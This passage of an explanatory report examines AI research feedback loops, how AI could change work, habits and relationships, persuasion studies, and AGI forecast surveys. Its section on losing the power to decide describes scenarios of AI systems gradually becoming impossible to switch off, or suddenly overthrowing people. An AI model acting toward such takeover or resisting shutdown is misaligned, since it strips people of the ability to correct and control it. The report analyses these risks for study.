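The 15% threshold also leaves out revenue. Better models bring in more money, which companies can use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but have not estimated its strength. As a crude illustration, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best ECI scores have risen about 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth and companies spent the money on chips, the revenue loop would contribute about 0.5 toward the total of 1 needed to sustain an acceleration. The software loop, at 9% per point, contributes about 0.6, so together they would slightly exceed 1. The revenue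 loop's true contribution is probably smaller, because revenue also grows when more people start using existing models, and chip factories cannot expand as fast as a company's budget. Still, AI progress as a whole might sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so on its own.

### What METR's November estimate changes

Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation before METR reported that Anthropic's staff now estimated their uplift at about 12. Replacing 4 with 12 alone raises the return from 9% to 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. But the 12 refers to a newer internal model, which presumably scores well above Opus 4.8. If it scores more than two points higher, the return falls back below the threshold. If it scores 25 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, the return is 10%.

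The most recent change is more informative than this average, because the condition concerns what the next improvement will add. Staff reported that their uplift had doubled from Mythos 5 to the newest model. That meets the 15% threshold only if the two models are less than about five ECI points apart. The best models gain five points in about four months at their long-run pace, and in a little over two months at 1.9 times that pace. Since the staff's reports were a few months apart, this comparison alone can't show whether Anthropic meets the threshold.

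Research productivity probably rose less than these reports suggest. In Cotra's model, doubling labour increases total research effort by only 41%, so the two models would have to be within about two and a half points of each other.

METR's headline estimate does not test the condition directly. A self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when outside inputs stop growing, but Anthropic's inputs were still growing during the assessment. METR did not measure how fast progress would have been with compute, staff and the budget for running agents held fixed. A company that kept adding all three could double its pace without the acceleration being self-sustaining.

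The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to attribute to the loop.

Ord shows that even precise measurements of the returns over a limited period, such as a year, cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how those returns will change. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look alarming but could continue in the same pattern without ever reaching infinity. He suggests also tracking how quickly the generation time falls, and thinks governments might require companies to report it.

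METR's findings weaken some of the objections. Infobae reports that METR tentatively found no major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data. If experiments already severely limited research, METR would probably have seen signs of it at a company whose staff felt many times more productive. The result also fits Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that the feedback would strengthen. It makes a self-sustaining loop more likely than their September calculation suggested, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has one.

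The companies already have much of the data that would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of new technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. The spending split matters most for the compute objection. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had found no public figures for how much any leading developer spends running AI for its own research.

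## Whether human life and human nature could change within years

Faster research inside AI companies would change software first. That software would change people's lives only once they used it, and human nature only if people themselves became different. Writers who predict such a transformation rarely specify which of four possible changes they mean.

- **Work and social roles:** AI takes over enough work to change how people earn a living and what others need them for.
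- **Habits of mind and relationships:** people think, learn and keep company differently because they do much of it with AI.
- **Biology:** drugs, gene editing or implants alter people's bodies and brains.
- **Who decides:** AI systems make the decisions that shape the world, and people can no longer overrule them.

Work and habits have already begun to change modestly. Changing human biology would require new medicine, and humans would lose control only if AI became much more capable or much more trusted than it is today.

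### What "human nature" refers to

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than the environment. By "typical" he meant a statistical pattern, like the distribution of height. By this definition, AI would not change human nature just by changing what people do. If a generation stopped memorising facts because AI could supply them, its children would still have the same inborn capacity to memorise.

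Human genes change slowly unless somebody intervenes. Natural selection usually needs many generations to make a rare trait common, and a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years.

The philosopher David Hull argued in 1986 that humans have no nature. Since Darwin, biologists have treated a species as a branch on the tree of life, and an animal belongs to the branch because of its ancestry, whatever its traits. A person who never learns to speak is still human. If a "nature" is an essence, a set of inner features that makes something a member of its kind, then no species has one, and there is no human nature for AI to change.

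Hull's conclusion depends on treating natures as essences. In *Plea for human nature*, Machery drops that requirement and defines human nature as the properties people tend to have because of how the species evolved. His examples include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak and fear of unexpected noises. By this definition, a trait would stop being part of human nature only if most of the world's eight billion people lost it. According to a review of Maria Kronfeldner's book *What's Left of Human Nature?*, other philosophers object to requiring that a trait be typical. On one alternative account, human nature is the pattern in how traits develop across all human lives, including unusual ones. Children who grew up with AI might develop in new ways, and it isn't obvious whether that would change the pattern or reveal a previously unseen part of it.

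On Fukuyama's or Machery's definition, human nature could not plausibly change within years without direct intervention in people's bodies. In everyday speech, "human nature" often also covers how people think, love and treat one another, which can change much faster.

### Changing biology on purpose

Editing embryos would change the human population slowly even if it were safe, legal and universal. About 130 million children are born each year. If every child born from 2030 onwards carried an edited gene, these children would make up about 8% of the world's population by 2035, and the oldest would be five. They would take roughly 40 years to become the majority.

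Treating adults avoids the wait for new generations, but the treatments take time to develop. Scientists showed in 2012 that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen places. Regulators first approved a CRISPR-based medicine in late 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. The treatment requires removing a patient's cells, editing them, and giving the patient chemotherapy before returning them, so it could not quickly reach billions of people.

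Drugs can spread much faster. US regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and in 2024 about one in eight American adults told the health research organisation KFF that they had taken a drug of its type. These drugs reduce appetite, a trait about as typical and deeply evolved as any in humans. The effect fades when people stop taking them, and the first drug of this type reached the US market in 2005. Still, the example suggests that an approved drug with a strong effect on mood, attention or attachment could change the behaviour of many people within a few years. AI would affect this timetable mainly before approval, during discovery and testing.

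### A century of science in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They start from two trends. The cost of running a model with a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year.

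This difference matters little while AI contributes only a small share of research. But suppose AI contributes as much as all human researchers. If its contribution grows 25-fold over the next year, total research effort becomes 13 times as large.

Progress would rise by less than effort. If it rises with the square root of effort, as in Cotra's model of AI research, a 13-fold increase in effort makes progress 3.6 times as fast. A second year of the same growth would make effort about 313 times as large as at the start and progress almost 18 times as fast. So the argument can hold even with fairly strong diminishing returns, provided that the trends continue and experiments do not impose a hard limit.

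MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the fall in cost is less secure than it looks. It relies partly on the price of matching GPT-3.5's performance on one broad test, which fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens in under three years. That drop shows how quickly an old ability became cheap, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of research at the level of the best scientists.

To show what such a pace would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought would not speed up, so they compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.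 They expect worse decisions as a result, even if AI advisers help.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei similarly forecast that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He said the possible results included a doubling of the human lifespan and much more control over weight, appearance and reproduction. The five to ten years would begin only once powerful AI exists. If it arrived in 2027, the period would end between 2032 and 2037, and most people would receive the treatments later still.

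MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be slower in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI cut discovery time to almost nothing, the total would fall from 12 years to about eight, making the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast.

Amodei replies that trials often take so long because most drugs have small effects. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Companies developed Covid vaccines that worked well in less than a year, but they also had emergency funding, and Covid was so common that differences between the trial groups appeared quickly. But a trial of whether a drug taken at 50 helps people live to 120 would last for decades, unless regulators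 accepted some measurable sign of slower ageing instead.

Many results can arrive together even if the first ones take a long time. If AI found ten years' worth of good drugs in one year, patients might notice nothing for eight years while the drugs were being tested, and then receive them all at once, if hospitals could recruit enough volunteers to run the trials in parallel. The same could happen with new materials and machines, which have to wait for factories and power stations. Institutional work is harder to do in parallel, because a parliament with ten times as many inventions to regulate cannot hold ten times as many careful debates.

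### Work and social roles

Work could change without new medicine or factories, but employers would have to adopt AI and reorganise jobs around it, and people who lost work would need other sources of income and status. If organisations adapt slowly, as one theory holds, this will take decades. The latest figures, however, show change at very different speeds.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031. The date could be earlier, because new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption. However, a firm can use AI without changing how anyone works.

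The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may need time to learn how to profit from agents, or they may be expanding unprofitable projects.

Individuals do not have to wait for their employers to adopt AI. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 41% of employed Americans aged 18 to 29 and 43% of those aged 30 to 49 had used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 18% of those aged 65 and over.

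The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study ADP's payroll records for millions of American workers. In 2025 they reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers.

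The 2025 study compared workers within the same firms, so a firm's general troubles cannot easily explain the gap. But the occupations most exposed to AI include programming, where employers hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and a later correction could have hit junior staff hardest. Much of the gap could also come from employers hiring fewer graduates, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

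Even without mass unemployment, a widening gap could change how people enter a profession. Junior lawyers and programmers learn by doing simple work under supervision, and that is the work AI does most easily. If firms stopped giving it to beginners, the resulting shortage of experienced staff would become obvious only years later.

Many Americans expect larger changes. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, a research group at Elon University, reports from a recent survey that most adults expect fewer jobs for people, pay too low for a decent living and less meaningful work.

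### Reliance on AI

Habits can change faster than jobs because no employer or regulator has to agree. A person only has to use AI often enough to lose practice at something, or to start expecting different things of other people.

One of the best measurements of how skills decline without practice comes from medicine. In 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and some in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so the result suggests even a well-established skill might decline within months.

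The researchers did not assign procedures at random, however, so doctors may have used AI for different kinds of patients, or had heavier workloads after it arrived. They also did not test whether the skill came back with practice, which would distinguish a temporary habit from a lasting loss.

### AI companions

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI for emotional or social purposes. It estimates that such people make up 27% of adult internet users. The definition is broad, since it includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months.

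Narrower uses are much less common. Within this group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely (about 5% of all adult internet users), 9% had used it for romantic chat (about 2%), and nearly a third considered their chatbot a friend (about 8%).

According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 82% of these relationships had lasted no more than about two years. That is fast for a new kind of relationship to appear, even among a minority of the population. Some users also described a real attachment to AI, with 39% saying they had told it things they would not tell other people and 24% saying they would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. But 59% preferred talking to friends and family, and only 11% preferred AI.

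About a third of the same users thought their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 15% thought it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality. Only 6% said it sometimes discouraged them from talking to others. One in five had asked AI whether they were using it in a healthy way.

A survey at one point in time cannot show whether AI makes people lonelier or lonely people choose AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 participants run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice chatbots and to different conversation topics. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it, though, so this result doesn't prove that heavy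 use caused the loneliness.

### Persuasion

AI could also change what people believe and do. A preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

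An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), helps explain how developers could make AI so persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 different models. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, more than a third of the change in opinion remained.

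The donation result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. But people often give to charity gladly, so donating may not be against their interest. The participants had also agreed to take part in the experiments, whereas someone at home can ignore a chatbot that starts arguing about politics. The studies are good evidence that AI can persuade people who pay attention to it, but they do not show how often people would.

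Persuasive AI could affect a society much faster than one person's habits change, because a company can release an improved model to millions of users in a day. A popular chatbot that moved opinion on a contested issue by two or three percentage points could decide a close election without changing how most people thought about anything else.

### What invited experts expect by 2035

For *Being Human in 2035*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would change "the essence of being human" over the following decade. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 301 people answered at least one question. The change would be "deep and meaningful" according to 38%, and "fundamental, revolutionary" according to another 23%. Half expected it to be about equally for better and for worse, while 23% expected it to be mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better.

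They also judged how AI would affect 12 traits by 2035.

| Trait | More negative change | More positive change |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex ideas | 50% | 21% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% | 12% |
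| Ability to act independently | 44% | 29% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% |
| Ability to analyse one's own thinking | 36% | 27% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% |
| Innovation and creativity | 30% | 39% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% |

The experts' reasons in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) mostly concern habits. Many feared that people would take shortcuts instead of thinking, or lose patience with human relationships once they had an AI companion that made no demands. The optimists expected AI to take over trivial tasks and leave people more attention for important ones. Some thought it could also help people notice their own biases.

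The centre's summary overstates the experts' pessimism by reporting that "most" expected mainly negative change in nine of the traits. At most half of the experts gave a negative answer on any single trait.

The canvass is weak evidence, partly because the centre did not choose the experts at random. It directly invited more than 2,000 people, many of them known from its earlier studies, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. At most about 15% of the people who received it responded. People who expect AI to change humanity profoundly are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. That would inflate the 61% who foresaw deep or revolutionary change, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias.

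The wording of the questions may also have influenced the answers. One question asked about the effects of "the coming Humanity-Plus-AI future", and the essay prompt referred to people's "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI", so both presented a large change as settled. The respondents included many technologists, consultants and futurists, whose knowledge of AI does not make them experts on how empathy or identity develops. The questions also did not define the traits precisely enough for anyone to check in 2035 whether social intelligence had declined.

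The American public was even more pessimistic about some of the same traits. In a 2025 poll of about 1,000 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good to social and emotional intelligence, and 9% expected the reverse, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Americans Expect AI to Harm Many Essential Human Abilities by 2035* (2025). The poll shows what Americans fear, but they have no special way of knowing what will happen.

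The Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed experts again early in 2026. Its report, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), found that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society within ten years or less. The Center Square's *Coordinated resilience infrastructure is needed in age of AI* reports that more than 4,000 people were invited and 386 responded, fewer than one in ten. AI could play a much larger role in daily life without changing anyone's character, so the 82% figure doesn't show that the experts expected human nature to change. Many were more worried that people would gradually stop making decisions for themselves.

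### Losing the power to decide

Humans could lose their role as the main decision-makers even if their biology stayed the same. By Fukuyama's definition, a chimpanzee in a zoo has the same nature as one in the wild, but humans decide where it lives and what it eats.

Aguirre explains how this could happen to people in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. A chief executive whose rivals use AI to make better and faster decisions has to do the same, and a military commander faces similar pressure from an enemy. At first they check the system's advice. After it has been right many times, they understand less of its reasoning and have less cause to question it, until they only click "yes, go ahead". No single step looks like giving up control, but eventually nobody can switch the systems off without losing the services that depend on them.

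*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a version of this scenario in which people debate whether AI should be allowed to practise law, give medical advice or run a company while it already does all three. By the time they want to reverse course, no human institution still has the power to do it.

The argument assumes that AI becomes better than people at important decisions, that anyone who keeps deciding for themselves loses out to competitors who let AI decide, and that handing over decisions becomes hard to reverse. The competitive pressure is probably strongest between rival armies. Within a country, a law could require every company to have people approve certain decisions, so that all companies bear the same cost. But such a law would not help much if those people no longer understood the decisions they were approving.

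AI companies should be among the first places where this happens, since they have the best systems and strong reasons to use them. OpenAI's own figures show that its agents so far do very little high-level planning. People there have handed a great deal of work to agents but still make most of the decisions about what to work on.

Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, thinks that if AI companies stay on their present course, AI will most likely outperform any human at most economically and strategically important tasks within ten years (Stiennon, 2026). He sees several ways control could then pass to AI. The systems might overthrow people suddenly, or people might lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over a generation. Some governments and companies might also keep control of their own AI but fail to protect people from everyone else's.

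These routes would take very different amounts of time. A sudden takeover, of the kind Christiano fears could happen within a few years, would not have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. Gradual delegation depends on that adoption, which at its 2026 pace would take well over a few years to reach most governments and firms. Delegation could happen faster where a few large organisations make decisions for millions of people, because AI would need to run only those organisations.

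MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that people could use AI to take over. Whoever controlled the most advanced AI might no longer need the workers, soldiers and officials that rulers have always depended on. Humans would still make the decisions, but most people would have no part in them.

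## What surveys and forecasts say, and how well they have done

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters are often predicting different milestones. Some also disagree about when the same milestone will be reached.

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth and latest round. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results were published only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

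The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts as well as superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives their latest dates. The public website Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast and combines the results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller poll by the publication Cybernews.

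| Source | Date | Who answered | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI Futures Project forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | One system passes set tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |
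| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
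| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

Only the forecast by Lifland and colleagues takes account of METR's report of 5 November 2026. The survey and Metaculus figures all predate that report, the AI Impacts figures by almost two years, so they can't show whether the wider field has changed its forecast dates as Patel and the AI Futures Project have.

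The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date if that happens is 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

### Why the dates are decades apart

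In AI Impacts' survey, the wording of the question greatly affects the answer. Researchers from the same population gave 2042 as the date when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2098, 56 years later, as the date when every occupation would be fully automated. In the 2023 round, which Grace and her colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2037.

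Slow adoption cannot explain the gap. The question about tasks included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption", as AI Impacts records, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage. The question about occupations also asked when automation would become possible. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the difference is so large. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that respondents had not thought carefully about occupations. Another possibility is that "tasks" makes people think of separate pieces of work that AI already does well, while "occupations" makes them picture a nurse or a plumber at work.

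The published date also depends on how AI Impacts combines the answers. In 2023, half of those asked about tasks gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half certain of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for 65 years, and any year in between could be reported as the "median".

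For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single year. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests reporting that surveyed experts see a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range shows the uncertainty better than a single date, but it merges two questions that respondents clearly treated as different.

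Other forecasts distinguish between what AI can do and how much people use it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs in practice less than ten years after AGI arrives. Adding the two medians puts that second milestone at roughly 2044, so his forecast can look early or late depending on which milestone is quoted.

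In a March 2026 working paper, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues compared forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. They found a similar gap between expected capabilities and expected economic effects. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. This suggests that even the typical AI company employee did not expect the economy to be transformed by then.

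Definitions can't account for all the disagreement, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone excludes jobs that are mainly physical, so it should be easier to reach than AI Impacts' "every task", yet its experts gave a date eight years later than AI Impacts' respondents did. This may be partly because the institute asked panelists to predict what the panel would agree on. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 but thought experts would argue about it for five years would answer 2050.

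The institute has had trouble reporting such answers before. It first presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, then restored the wording of the question after criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say that events most closely matched the rapid scenario, which is a forecast of how panelists' opinions will divide, not the probability that the scenario will happen.

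### What AI researchers said in interviews

Surveys collect many forecast dates but few of the reasons behind them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 people invited. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

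The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 questions. Interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves, and what the risks and remedies were. Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

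Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

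Both groups also explained why the other might be wrong. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one objection after another, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. Some academics said their colleagues rewarded criticism and might treat anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and company researchers admitted that firm believers are more likely to take jobs there.

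The study is better at showing why people disagree than how many hold each view. Ten participants came through professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, or through other participants' recommendations. The first author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts. With seven company researchers and nine academics, replacing two or three participants could have changed the pattern.

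One participant suggested that a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity would be a sign of rapid acceleration. About a year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that their own productivity had increased twelvefold, although METR considered those estimates very weak evidence.

### How accurate the panels have been

No forecaster has a track record on AGI itself, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. Expert panels have often been too cautious in their shorter-term predictions, which can be checked.

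The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and notes that the institute's earlier work had found the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, also describes capabilities as improving faster than many experts had anticipated.

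Some forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses them, though its author thinks they should not change their views much as a result. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores, so benchmark results can help test forecasts that put this milestone early as well as those that put it late.

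An error in forecasting benchmarks does not necessarily mean an equal error in forecasting AGI. Some people expect AGI to arrive late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, so fast-rising scores are evidence against their view. Others expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores reveal much about ability to do real work. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, the company that Erdil co-founded. The panels' record is a reason to think their AGI dates are somewhat too late, but it does not show by how much.

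The older superforecaster predictions deserve less weight for another reason. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that superforecasters made them in 2022, before ChatGPT, and badly misjudged the growth of compute. Their skill was mostly in predicting political events in the near term, and it may not carry over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

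The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives an unusually full history of its members' forecasts. It lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as top-expert-dominating AI. The April 2026 figures subtract the year and a half that the group reported in its update that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
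|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027 because the group thought that was the single most likely year. Their medians were later, since a forecast can give 2027 more probability than any other year and still put most of the probability after it. When the group published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which exaggerated the delay. The group complained about the error but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

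The forecasts still shifted to later dates during 2025. In July, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 after correcting the group's model and considering evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November, he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo wrote that month that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Observer also reports that the group by then expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, but those years match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone.

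In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project said the dates changed mainly because METR's time horizons had been growing faster, a trend that newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued, and because Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to fully automate coding.

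The commercial success of coding agents also influenced the group. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade in August, judging that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. Their dates for the Automated Coder, assuming development went as fast as technically possible, differed widely at the late end.

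| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August update also introduced a simpler way to forecast automated coding. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as productive, that full automation corresponded to a productivity multiplier of 20, and that the multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months. That figure had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

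Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 was half the 4 that Anthropic's staff had reported in an April survey. If he had also halved their later figure of 12, the gain would have been 5 in November and reached 19 in under ten months, around August 2027. This calculation treats the staff's figure as if it applied to coding alone, but it shows how one new estimate could bring the date forward by nine months.

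In August the group felt "somewhat more confident" because three methods gave similar dates. Less than three months later, METR's report led it to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The agreement between methods had been a poor guide to how much the forecast might still change. Forecasters should move their dates in either direction when evidence changes, and one outcome that a model gave less than a 4% chance does not discredit the model. But moves of more than a year within months suggest that the latest date is provisional too.

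### Older forecasts that failed

AI researchers have forecast imminent success before. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. Simon also predicted, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

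Simon and Newell had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, and they expected other abilities to follow. Patel takes a similar risk in arguing from mathematics to AI research. Forecasters now have years of measured trends, which Simon and Newell lacked, but they still have to assume that success on problems with checkable answers will carry over to other work.

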